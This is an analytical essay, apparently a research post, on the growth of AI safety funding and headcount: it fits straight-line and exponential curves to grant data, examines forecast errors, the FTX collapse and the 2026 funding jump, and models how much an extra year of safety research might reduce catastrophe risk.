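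Manifund (2026), a platform for funding charitable projects, found similar gaps in the AI grants. For 2025, the database listed $324.3 million in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, less than the $351 million the organisation said it had committed to only part of that work. For 2026 so far, the database listed $240.6 million, but Coefficient Giving said it had committed $352 million in August alone. A plot of the published grants would therefore show a 26% fall from 2025 to 2026, even though 2026 was by far the funder's largest year.

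Grant labels have caused errors too. The downloadable version of the database kept only one label per grant, and many AI grants appeared under "Longtermism". In the comments on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a reader concluded from the download that the FTX Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI that year as Open Philanthropy, $20 million against $1.8 million. The post's author replied that a single Open Philanthropy grant from March, worth over $13 million, carried both labels, so it was missing from the AI total.

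Manifund also runs Trace, a broader database that, as of 2026, listed about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. It uses its own guesses for donors who don't report their funding, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes.

### A straight line through 2015–2021

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021. It converted the 107 grants to 2020 dollars and classified them using the labels on the website instead of those in the download. The line rises by $9.3 million a year (standard error $4.9 million) and has an $R^2$ of 0.42.

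The p-value is 0.11, meaning that if giving had no trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, 11% of the time. The analysis subtracted the p-value from 1 and reported 90% confidence that giving had grown, but a p-value isn't the probability that there is no trend. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a fall of $3 million a year to a rise of $22 million.

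The choice of labels affects the slope more than this uncertainty suggests. Fitting the same seven years with the labels from the download gives a slope of only $3.1 million a year for AI.

Extending the line and adding 1.75% inflation a year gave forecasts of $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. The analysis gave no range for either, but the published figures are enough to work one out. The standard error of the slope implies that yearly totals typically varied around the line by $s = 4.88\sqrt{28}$, or about $26 million. The standard error of a forecast for 2025, seven years after the middle of the period, is

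$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{7^2}{28}} \approx 1.7s$$

or about $44 million. With so few data points, the 95% range is 2.6 standard errors on each side. After inflation, that is $105 million plus or minus $123 million, so the range begins below zero.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected less. In July 2022 their typical forecasts were $70 million for 2025 and $125 million for 2030. The 2025 forecast came from the question *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (Charles, 2021). When the question closed in May 2025, the forecast had risen only to $75.5 million, and the middle half of the distribution ran from $46 million to $119 million.

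The figure most comparable to the forecasts is the $324.3 million in the main AI fund's public database. It is more than three times the straight-line forecast, more than four times the final Metaculus forecast, and above the top of the 95% range. Giving in 2025 already exceeded both forecasts made in 2022 for 2030.

Inflation explains little of the error. US prices rose by about a quarter from 2020 to 2025, much more than the analysis assumed, but using the true rate would raise the straight-line forecast only to about $120 million.

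### An exponential through the same seven years

Fitting an exponential to these grants doesn't require the seven yearly totals. The Poisson method, used earlier on the headcounts, chooses the curve that matches the data's total and also its weighted total, in which each year's value is multiplied by that year's distance from the middle of the period (negative for earlier years). A least-squares line matches the same two sums, so its slope and forecasts are enough to calculate them.

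The line passes through $30.9 million in 2018, the middle year, so the seven years total $216 million. If $k$ is the number of years since 2018, the exponential $Ae^{gk}$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=-3}^{3} Ae^{gk} = 216, \qquad \sum_{k=-3}^{3} k\,Ae^{gk} = 28 \times 9.34 = 262$$

in millions of 2020 dollars. The solution is $A = 25.1$ and $g = 0.329$, which is growth of 39% a year and a doubling time of 2.1 years.

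Between 2015 and 2021, the exponential curve is never more than $9 million from the straight line. The actual totals typically differed from the line by about three times that, so the data could not have shown which curve was right. The only yearly total available on its own doesn't show this either. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) resolved at $64.1 million for 2021, between the line's $59 million and the exponential's $67 million (both in 2020 dollars).

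After 2021 the curves separate quickly. The table extends both with the same inflation assumption as before and shows them in millions of dollars.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Recorded or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 82 | 137 | 46 |
| 2024 | 93 | 193 | 168 |
| 2025 | 105 | 273 | 324 |
| 2026 | 117 | 386 | over 1,000 |

The exponential's forecast for 2025 is only 16% too low, which looks impressive until one sees the other rows. In 2023 it was three times too high, and even the straight line was well above the actual giving. (The 2024 and 2026 figures come from Coefficient Giving's announcements and leave out some of its AI work, so a perfect match of scope would make both somewhat larger.)

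Another source suggests that funding stalled after 2021. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. Subtracting the $216 million given through 2021 leaves about $115 million for 2022 and however much of 2023 the total includes. The straight line predicts about $150 million for those two years, and the exponential predicts about $230 million.

Giving levelled off or fell for two years, then more than tripled in 2024 and doubled in 2025. The exponential curve was about right for 2025 because two large errors cancelled out.

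### A few donors and a few grants

Fitted curves work best when a total is the sum of many small, independent decisions. That is at least partly true of a field's headcount, but its funding depends on a handful of people.

Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that money from other donors had more than doubled, to over $200 million. Total giving across all causes was around $1 billion, so Good Ventures still provided about four fifths. SFF depends mainly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki puts SFF's 2025 round at $34 million, 86% of it for AI safety.

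A few grants make up most of each donor's giving. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, over three times what the entire field was expected to spend that year. Shifting a grant of that size from 2021 to 2018 would reduce the slope of the 2015–2021 line by $3.2 million a year, or about a third.

The distribution of grant sizes shows how often this should happen. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* tested the sizes against a normal distribution and a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the grant size follows a bell curve. The data ruled out the normal distribution ($p = 3\times10^{-20}$) but were consistent with the lognormal ($p = 0.3$).

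In a lognormal distribution, the mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million and its median grant was $257,000, a ratio of 6.5. If grant sizes are lognormal, $\sigma$ is about 1.9, and the largest 10% of grants would contain about three quarters of the money and the largest 1% about a third.

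If a funder makes $n$ independent grants a year from this distribution, the standard deviation of its yearly total, as a share of the average total, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}}$$

For the 15 or so grants a year in the 2015–2021 data, the formula gives 160%. The actual totals varied less, by about 84% of the average year, perhaps because a funder that makes one very large grant has less left for others. Even for the 189 grants listed for 2025, the formula gives 47%. Funding could rise or fall by half in a year just because of when a few large grants were awarded.

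80,000 Hours averaged three years of grants for this reason. Averaging smooths the series, but neighbouring years then share data, so the smoothness is not evidence for any curve. Averaging would also have hidden much of the rise since 2024.

### The collapse of FTX

Averaging would not have helped in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, opened that February and had promised about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund closed. Recipients of donations made in the three months before the bankruptcy risked having to return them.

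In the summer of 2022, *Historical EA funding data* counted $139.5 million of grants for long-term causes, including AI, and projected roughly $200 million for the year. One reader calculated that $97 million of the money already granted, or 70%, had come from FTX. The projection assumed that the FTX fund would keep giving. This was reasonable given the record of grants, which did not reflect the risk in the exchange's accounts.

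The potential loss was much larger than the grants. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* notes that Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022. That was about half of all the money committed to effective altruism at its peak. Any curve fitted to this wealth before November would have continued smoothly upwards.

An exponential with random errors allows for good and bad years, but it has no term for the sudden loss of a donor who provides most of the growth. A forecaster could add a yearly chance that each large donor stops giving, but could not estimate that chance from the AI safety data, because there has been only one such loss.

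### The jump in 2026

The next break in the trend was upwards. The table shows funding from the five largest funders, in millions of dollars. The SFF figure for 2025 includes the 14% that went to other causes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Funder's own forecast in September |
| Longview Philanthropy | over 60 | about 350 | Twice the apparent total for January to June |
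| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | about 250 | Estimate from $130 million announced by summer |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's plan |
| SFF | 34 | 20 to 40 | Funder's plan |

On these figures, the total would rise from $475 million to about $1.7 billion. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 74% to 58%, but four funders would still provide nearly all the money.

Part of the rise may not be real. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reports on its website the total it has directed to reducing AI risk since 2018. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. But Longview also reported directing over $60 million in 2025 alone, which would leave less than $29 million of the year-end total for 2018 through 2024, and it had said only that 2025 was more than double 2024. The website was probably out of date or used a narrower definition, in which case some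 of the $177 million increase belongs to earlier years. Doubling the increase to estimate a full year would then make the error worse.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The programme that funds AI safety also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Counting all of the programme's spending as AI safety would include work in the 2026 total that the earlier totals exclude.

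Coefficient Giving's own increase is much better documented. In July it announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is nearly as large as everything in the 2024 row of the first table. Coefficient Giving also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The Redwood and Epoch grants count as $138 million of commitments in 2026 but pay out only about $58 million a year.

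Some of the causes look temporary. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. Faster decisions bring forward grants that would otherwise have come in 2027, but removing this delay can only do so once. Organisations also need time to hire before they can spend the money. On the other hand, Coefficient Giving described staff time as its main constraint and was recruiting more grantmakers. Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, so $1 billion works out at about $23 million each.

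### Adding 2026 to the fits

The next table shows how adding the planned $1 billion for 2026 to the series at the start of this section changes the forecasts for 2030. The fits treat every figure as if it measured the same thing.

| Curve | Forecast for 2030 from data to 2025 | With the 2026 plan included |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $340 million | $700 million |
| Exponential, fitted to logs | $2.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
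| Exponential, fitted to raw totals | $12 billion | $46 billion |

The new point raises the slope of the straight line from $24 million to $50 million a year, but the line's forecast for 2030 is still below what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The log fit is the most stable, with growth rising from 55% to 60% a year, because it gives the small totals from 2014 to 2017 as much weight as the recent ones. The raw fit is close to useless because its growth rate jumps from 104% to 162% a year, and its forecast for 2030 alone is nearly as large as all the money available to effective altruism in mid-2022.

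Present donors could not sustain any of these growth rates for long. A recent estimate put Moskovitz's wealth at a little over $12 billion. If AI safety giving started at $1 billion a year and doubled annually, cumulative giving would pass that amount in the fourth year, ignoring investment returns and his giving to other causes. Continued exponential growth requires new donors, and past funding data doesn't show when they will arrive.

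It is also better to fit the curve only to data through 2025 and mark the 2026 plan separately until the final figures appear. The $1 billion is what one funder expected in September to promise by the end of the year. If some large grants are delayed until January, 2026 will look smaller and 2027 larger, and a fit that used the plan will have the wrong slope in both years. Marking the plan separately still shows that it is far above the log fit's $460 million for 2026.

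### Share prices and donations from AI company staff

Coefficient Giving is preparing for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. Smith (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in September for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of the wealth that could fund this giving is in AI companies. One estimate, which already allows for further growth in Anthropic's value, is that the company's founders, employees and sympathetic investors may have pledged or intend to give $100 billion to $200 billion. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money would go to causes other than AI safety.

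A fall in AI share prices would shrink this wealth, and the 2026 figures above make no allowance for one.

Even a large fall in the value of its stake should hardly affect the OpenAI Foundation's grants in the short run. The stake was worth about $220 billion earlier in 2026, so $250 million in grants is roughly 0.1% of it, and would still be only 0.2% if the stake lost half its value. However, the foundation has to sell shares to raise cash, and selling is less attractive after a fall.

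Employees are more exposed, because many hold most of their wealth in one company and can't easily sell before it lists on a stock exchange. Longterm Wiki describes Anthropic as preparing for a possible listing in 2026. A weak market could delay a listing or make staff wait for a better price, which would push donations into a later year without changing how much people eventually give.

The percentage of their shares that donors give each year matters more than the share price. If $100 billion of Anthropic shares were set aside for charity and the owners gave 1% a year to AI safety, they would give $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's whole plan for 2026. A 25% fall in the share price would reduce that to $750 million, but giving 3% instead would raise it to $2.25 billion even after the fall.

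## From a growth curve to the value of one more year

Money and recruits matter here because of the research they produce before transformative AI arrives. The growth curve determines how much research one more year would add. Each year's headcount adds to cumulative effort, the total FTE-years worked on AI safety up to a given date, and calculating that total is simple arithmetic. How much each addition reduces risk depends on the returns to effort. Nobody has measured those returns, so this step depends on which assumption one finds plausible.

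### How much work the extra year adds

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2031 instead of the end of 2030, the technical field has one more year to work, 2031. The field starts with 604 FTEs in 2025. In 2031 it would have about 1,900 FTEs if it grows by 21% a year, 830 if it adds 38 a year (the slope of the straight line fitted earlier), and 600 if it stays the same size.

To express the extra year as a share of all the work done by then, we also need the past total. The constant-size series adds up to about 3,340 FTE-years from 2010 to 2025. With 21% growth, the field works another 5,550 FTE-years from 2026 to 2030, for a total of about 8,880. The work done in 2031 adds 21% to that total.

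The table repeats the calculation for three arrival dates. It shows the FTE-years that one further year would add, with the increase in cumulative effort in brackets.

| Arrival at the end of | 21% growth | 38 more people a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,070 (22%) | 720 (15%) | 600 (13%) |
| 2030 | 1,900 (21%) | 830 (12%) | 600 (9.5%) |
| 2035 | 4,920 (21%) | 1,020 (8.9%) | 600 (6.4%) |

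The choice of growth curve matters less when arrival is sooner. If arrival comes at the end of 2027, the extra year contains 1.8 times as much work under exponential growth as in a field that has stopped growing, and if it comes at the end of 2035, eight times as much.

The past total depends on the back-casting rule. Under the linear rule, the same list gives only about 1,890 past FTE-years, which raises the three shares for 2030 to 26%, 15% and 12%. Their order and rough spacing stay the same.

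### Logarithmic returns

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort buys the same amount of progress. If $E$ is cumulative effort and $c$ is a constant, progress is $c\ln E$ plus another constant. An extra year with $N$ people then adds

$$c\ln\left(1+\frac{N}{E}\right) \approx c\,\frac{N}{E}$$

so the value of the year depends on the share $N/E$, which is the percentage in the table.

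For a field that has grown exponentially for a long time, cumulative effort at date $T$ is

$$E = \int_{-\infty}^{T} N_0e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{N(T)}{g}$$

and the share is simply $g$, however late the year comes. For a field that has grown in a straight line from zero for $T$ years, $N = bT$ and $E = bT^2/2$, so the share is $2/T$. For one that has had the same size for $T$ years, it is $1/T$. After 20 years, another year adds 10% on the straight line and 5% in the flat field. After 40 years, both figures have halved.

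Real fields change course, and a small piece of calculus shows what happens then. The growth rate of the share is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{N}{E} = \frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} - \frac{N}{E}$$

So the share rises when the field's percentage growth rate is higher than the share, and falls when it is lower. In 2025, the technical field's share was 604 out of 3,340, or 18%. Growth of 21% a year, a continuous rate of 0.19, keeps the share close to that level. If hiring stopped, the share would start falling immediately. The curves still give similar results for 2027 because they start from the same 18%.

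As a field's growth levels off, the value of one more year falls more slowly than the growth rate. At the midpoint of a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen to half of its initial value $r$, but one year's share of the cumulative total is still $r/(2\ln 2)$, or 72% of $r$.

The logarithm itself has some support. In his talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that a problem's tractability, the progress made for each percentage increase in resources, stays constant as people work on it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this assumption alone implies progress proportional to the logarithm of total resources.

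Cotton-Barratt also proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many different problems, where people first solve the ones that need the fewest resources. If resources grow exponentially, such an area should make progress at a steady rate. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. New drug approvals in the US also rose roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reports that people proved a roughly constant percentage of open mathematical conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially.

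These examples are only loosely relevant to AI safety, because a count of drugs or theorems can keep rising forever, while a probability of catastrophe can't keep falling by the same number of points. Cotton-Barratt also noted that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons.

Estimating a field's returns requires a measure of its output. In Cotton-Barratt's example, if funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total research adds about 0.6 months. Economists sometimes divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs, a method that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes as limited. AI safety has no agreed measure of output to use in either calculation.

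Returns may also be better than logarithmic in a field this young. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. If progress is proportional to $\sqrt{E}$, the extra year after 2030 is worth 2.6 times as much with 21% growth as with none, compared with 2.1 times under logarithmic returns.

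### The estimate of one percentage point a year

Superintelligence is AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese estimates that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of delay would lower this by about one percentage point by allowing another year of alignment research. At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years.

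The starting figure is a compromise between two estimates. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated 10% for this century, assuming a serious effort to prevent catastrophe. McAleese called all these estimates very uncertain and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

McAleese also assumed that risk falls in a straight line. McAleese expected diminishing returns, because researchers solve the easier problems first, but also expected progress to speed up as the field gained researchers and as their work became more relevant, with existing AI coming to resemble the first superintelligence. McAleese guessed that these three effects would roughly cancel out, and added that even if progress were uneven, its average rate would be linear. That last point doesn't support the assumption, because any curve has an average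 rate, and risk could still fall many times faster in the 2020s than in the 2060s.

A reviewer of the project doubted the straight line. They said they would be very surprised if cutting the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, even with more researchers, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that growth and relevance were supposed to offset the diminishing returns, but accepted that the paper might have underestimated how strongly returns diminish.

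The reviewer's exception is exactly right under logarithmic returns, because exponential growth in effort makes $\ln E$ rise linearly and risk therefore falls linearly. At 21% growth, a fall of one point a year corresponds to 3.6 points for each doubling of cumulative effort. With the same returns and arrival at the end of 2030, the extra year is worth about 0.6 points if the field adds 38 people a year and about 0.5 points if it doesn't grow.

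However, the growth would have to last for all 50 years. Fifty years of 21% annual growth would multiply the field by nearly 14,000, turning McAleese's 277 technical researchers of 2022 into 3.8 million. At the 28% rate McAleese estimated in 2022, there would be more than 60 million. So even if one point a year is roughly right today, it can't be right for all 50 years.

McAleese mainly uses the estimate to compare a year's delay with the other existential risks that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, around 1/300 of one point, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

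Risks from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are closer in size to the estimated benefit of delay. Using Ord's figures, McAleese put them at about 8% for the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so the estimated benefit of a year's delay could be twelve times too high before delay stopped reducing total risk. But the risks may not be spread evenly, and if several dangerous inventions arrived in one decade, waiting through that decade would add much more risk.

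Newer guesses suggest that a year could be worth much more than a percentage point. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort. The gap is 68 points, or about seven per year. But the plans differ in political will as well as time, and a year in which governments enforce a slow, careful takeoff is not comparable to an ordinary year of research.

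### Power-law returns

Logarithmic returns eventually take risk below zero, which is impossible. A power law avoids this by making each doubling of effort cut risk by the same percentage:

$$R = R_0\left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $R_0$ and $E_0$ are today's risk and cumulative effort, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly risk responds to effort. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the effort halves the risk.

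We have a reason to expect this shape if we know almost nothing about how hard the problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty, then updates on the resources people have already spent without success. This gives a Pareto distribution for the total resources required, so the chance that the problem needs more than $E$ falls as a power of $E$. If catastrophe follows whenever the work is unfinished at arrival, risk falls the same way. The theory doesn't determine $\alpha$, but the paper suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved.

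Under exponential growth, $E = E_0e^{gt}$, so

$$R = R_0e^{-\alpha gt}$$

and risk falls by a constant percentage each year. The fall in percentage points gets smaller as the risk does. To match McAleese's first year, in which risk goes from 50% to 49%, 21% growth requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.106. The table applies the same $\alpha$ further down.

| Fall in risk | Cumulative effort needed | Time at 21% growth |
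|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 1.2 times as much | 1 year |
| 25% to 24% | 1.5 times as much | 2 years |
| 10% to 9% | 2.7 times as much | 5 years |
| 2% to 1% | 690 times as much | 34 years |

So the reviewer was too generous in allowing that exponential growth could rescue the straight line. After 50 years of 21% growth, risk would still be 18% instead of zero. For risk to fall by a constant amount $k$ each year under a power law, cumulative effort has to grow at the rate

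$$\frac{k}{\alpha R}$$

which rises as $R$ falls. That is faster than exponential growth, and it becomes infinite as risk approaches zero.

The calculation also shows that one point a year is a pessimistic estimate of what research achieves. An $\alpha$ of 0.106 means that doubling all the work ever done on AI safety would cut the risk by only 7%, from 50% to about 46%. If $\alpha$ were 1, a year of 21% growth would cut the risk from 50% to 41%. The headcount data don't help to choose between these values, and the choice makes a bigger difference than the choice of growth curve.

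A constant percentage fall is also what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes in the simplest model of how long to wait. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live for about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy when risk falls each year by more than

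$$m_0(1-R) - m_1$$

With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and a risk of 50%, this comes to about 1.2 percentage points a year. McAleese's figure of one point is just below that threshold, so launching immediately would be best on this measure. Counting future generations can reverse that, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but far less from a delay.

### When the extra year comes

So far every FTE-year has counted the same, but research done just before transformative AI may be worth more than research done decades earlier. An essay for the Global Priorities Project calls this problem "nearsightedness". People working far ahead of a threat may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, or do work that later tools would have made easy. The essay describes it as quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same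 research done later. Recruitment may instead be worth more when done early, since an hour spent building the movement then might produce a hundred hours of later work.

This seems to support McAleese's argument that rising relevance offsets diminishing returns. For the value of a delay, though, it depends on the kind of delay. Suppose research loses a fraction of its value for every year between doing it and the arrival of transformative AI, at a continuous rate $\rho$. In a field that has long grown exponentially, the relevant effort at arrival is

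$$\frac{N(T)}{g+\rho}$$

If slower AI progress delays arrival by a year, the added year's work is highly relevant, but all earlier work is now a year further from arrival and loses some of its value. The two effects cancel, so total relevant effort still grows at $g$, as it would if work never lost relevance.

A pause is better at the end, when developers have a nearly finished system, because the earlier research keeps its value while people study that system. The extra year then adds $g+\rho$. In one model of AI safety spending, $\rho$ is 3% a year, with a range of 1% to 20%. With $g = 0.19$, the extra year is worth a 22% increase in relevant effort at the central figure and 39% at the top of the range.

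Bostrom expects the difference to be larger still. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its precursors, and progress is moderate. Once they have the real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at the earlier moderate pace, and finally very slow progress. On this view, the first months after AGI are worth more than a year before it, so it can make sense to reach AGI sooner and pause there, provided developers really would pause.

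Part of the rapid progress would come from using the AI itself for safety research, so the number of human FTEs would be a poor measure of how much work was done that year.

### From headcount to progress

All of this assumes that twice as many people do twice as much useful work in a year. McAleese defended something close to this in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, using Lotka's law, an old rule about how many papers scientists write. If $C$ people in a field have published one article, the number who have published $X$ articles is

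$$Y = \frac{C}{X^n}$$

where $n$ is usually about 2. McAleese found that 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum best. With $C = 80$, about 80 people write one post, 16 write two and 6 write three. Doubling $C$ doubles every one of these numbers, and so doubles the total.

That result is built into the formula. It holds if newcomers have the same mix of prolific and unproductive people as the existing field, which is the assumption one would want to test. McAleese also acknowledged that more posts may not mean faster progress. Extra people help if they can divide large problems into parts. McAleese thought a bigger field would still help even if quality matters more than quantity, because it would contain more talented people.

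The gain from having more talent to choose from could be small. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone who generates many proposals and keeps the best. For many distributions of quality, the expected quality of the best proposal improves no faster than the logarithm of the number of proposals, and for a bell curve it improves more slowly than that. If research ability followed a bell curve, growing the field from 500 to 1,000 people would raise the expected ability of its best researcher by only about 0.2 standard deviations. If a few people are many times better than everyone else, the gain could be much larger.

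Some alignment researchers think the main bottleneck is serial work, which has to happen in sequence and can't be sped up by adding people. In one toy model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on all at once, and the other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces and guarantees failure, even if all 900 person-years of the other work get done in exchange.

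In this model, 184 people are enough, and the 604 already in the field could add nothing by recruiting more, so the growth curve would not affect the value of an extra year. Most extra years would achieve nothing on their own, because the whole benefit would come with the year that completed the 25 years.

The researcher behind the model thought that inventing new concepts was the most serial kind of work. Einstein needed years of concentrated thought to develop general relativity, and some fields wait for a new generation to replace a bad framework. Observing how AI systems behave is more parallel, because many people can do it at once. A critic objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. The researcher answered that nobody yet understood alignment well enough to treat it as engineering.

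Much of today's technical work is experimental, so it is probably more parallel than the toy model implies. The Global Priorities Project essay also presented serial depth as the least certain of the effects it discussed. Its business examples involved delays of a couple of years at most, far less than 25.

Letting a year's output depend on headcount raised to some power connects the two extremes. A power of 1 means work divides perfectly, and a power of 0 means only calendar time counts. The table shows how much the extra year after 2030 adds to total output since 2010.

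| Yearly output proportional to | 21% growth | 38 more people a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 21% | 12% | 9.5% |
| $N^{0.5}$ | 12% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| $N^{0.3}$ | 8.5% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Calendar time only | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The more serial the work is, the less it matters which growth curve is right. With a power of 0.3, the extra year is only a third more valuable under exponential growth than under no growth.

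### What spending models assume

The power of 0.3 comes from the same spending model as the 3% loss of relevance, which was built to find how fast funders should spend their money before AGI arrives. With this power, doubling a year's research spending raises that year's output by only 23% ($2^{0.3} = 1.23$), because funders support the best projects first. The power was a guess, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6. If headcount rises in line with spending, the same power applies to headcount.

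In this model's central case, past research makes new research neither easier nor harder. The range is wide in both directions, because earlier work might open up more problems for people to share or leave only the hard ones. The chance of success follows an S-curve in preparedness, which combines research and influence over AI developers. A year's work therefore raises that chance most when preparedness is moderate, and little when it is very low or near the top. One reader thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable, so its assumptions are more useful here than its recommended spending rates.

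In a simpler model, money converts instantly into research at any scale, so crowding never reduces output. The model assumes that making AGI safe takes a fixed but unknown amount of research. If the field has done that much by the time AGI arrives, everything goes well, and otherwise everyone dies. The required amount has a lognormal distribution.

In this model, the value of an extra year is the probability that the required amount lies between the total without that year and the total with it. When the total is near the middle of the distribution of required amounts, this probability is roughly proportional to the increase in $\ln E$, so returns are approximately logarithmic. When the total is far below the middle, an extra year adds very little value.

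The uncertainty about the required amount should be very wide. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese gave two extreme examples of how much work a technical problem can need. Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone, while the Apollo programme took about 400,000 FTEs. The next table shows how many percentage points the extra year after 2030 adds to the chance of success for three possible medians, assuming that one standard deviation is a factor of ten.

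| Median effort required | 21% growth | 38 more people a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 FTE-years | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 FTE-years | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 FTE-years | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

McAleese's one point is well within this range. Raising growth from zero to 21% multiplies the value of an extra year by two to three, while moving from the smallest median to the largest divides it by eight or more. A better headcount would reduce the uncertainty about growth, but only evidence about the difficulty of alignment could reduce the uncertainty about the median.

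## Whether growth follows the calendar or AI progress

Every curve so far plots the field's size against the date, so a headcount curve gives the same figure for 2029 whatever AI can do by then. That is harmless when describing the past, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much safety work would be lost if transformative AI arrived early. If people join the field because AI has become more impressive, faster AI progress would also bring their hiring forward, and less work would be lost than a date-based curve implies.

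### What a lost year costs

Suppose the field has 604 technical FTEs in 2025 and grows by 21% a year, and transformative AI is expected at the end of 2030. Suppose AI progress then speeds up, so that five years of progress take four. The table shows the number of FTEs each year.

| Year | Arrival in 2030, as expected | Arrival in 2029, growth follows the calendar | Arrival in 2029, growth follows AI |
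|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 731 | 731 | 767 |
| 2027 | 884 | 884 | 973 |
| 2028 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 1,234 |
| 2029 | 1,295 | 1,295 | 1,567 |
| 2030 | 1,567 | | |
| Total | 5,550 | 3,980 | 4,540 |

If growth follows the calendar, the field loses its last and largest year, about 1,570 FTE-years of work. If growth follows AI progress, the field still reaches 1,567 people before the end and loses about 1,010 FTE-years, roughly a third less.

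The loss is smaller still if AI progress jumps forward by a year at the start of 2026 and hiring reacts at once. The field then skips its smallest year and loses 731 FTE-years. If hiring takes a year to catch up, the field loses 884 FTE-years.

### Why past data can't separate the two

Both influences fit into one formula:

$$N = N_0e^{at+bx}$$

Here $t$ is time in years and $x$ is AI progress, measured as the number of years it would have taken at the old pace. The passage of time contributes $a$ to the growth rate and AI progress contributes $b$. While AI improves steadily, $x$ and $t$ rise together, so we can use headcounts to estimate only the sum $a+b$, which is 0.19 for growth of 21% a year. Estimating $a$ and $b$ separately requires data from a period when the pace of AI progress changed.

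AI progress may have sped up around 2024, judging by METR's shorter doubling times for recent models. If hiring closely followed AI progress, new technical organisations should have brought in more people that year. McAleese's list shows no such rise, but it probably omits many of the newest organisations, so this is only weak evidence that growth follows the calendar.

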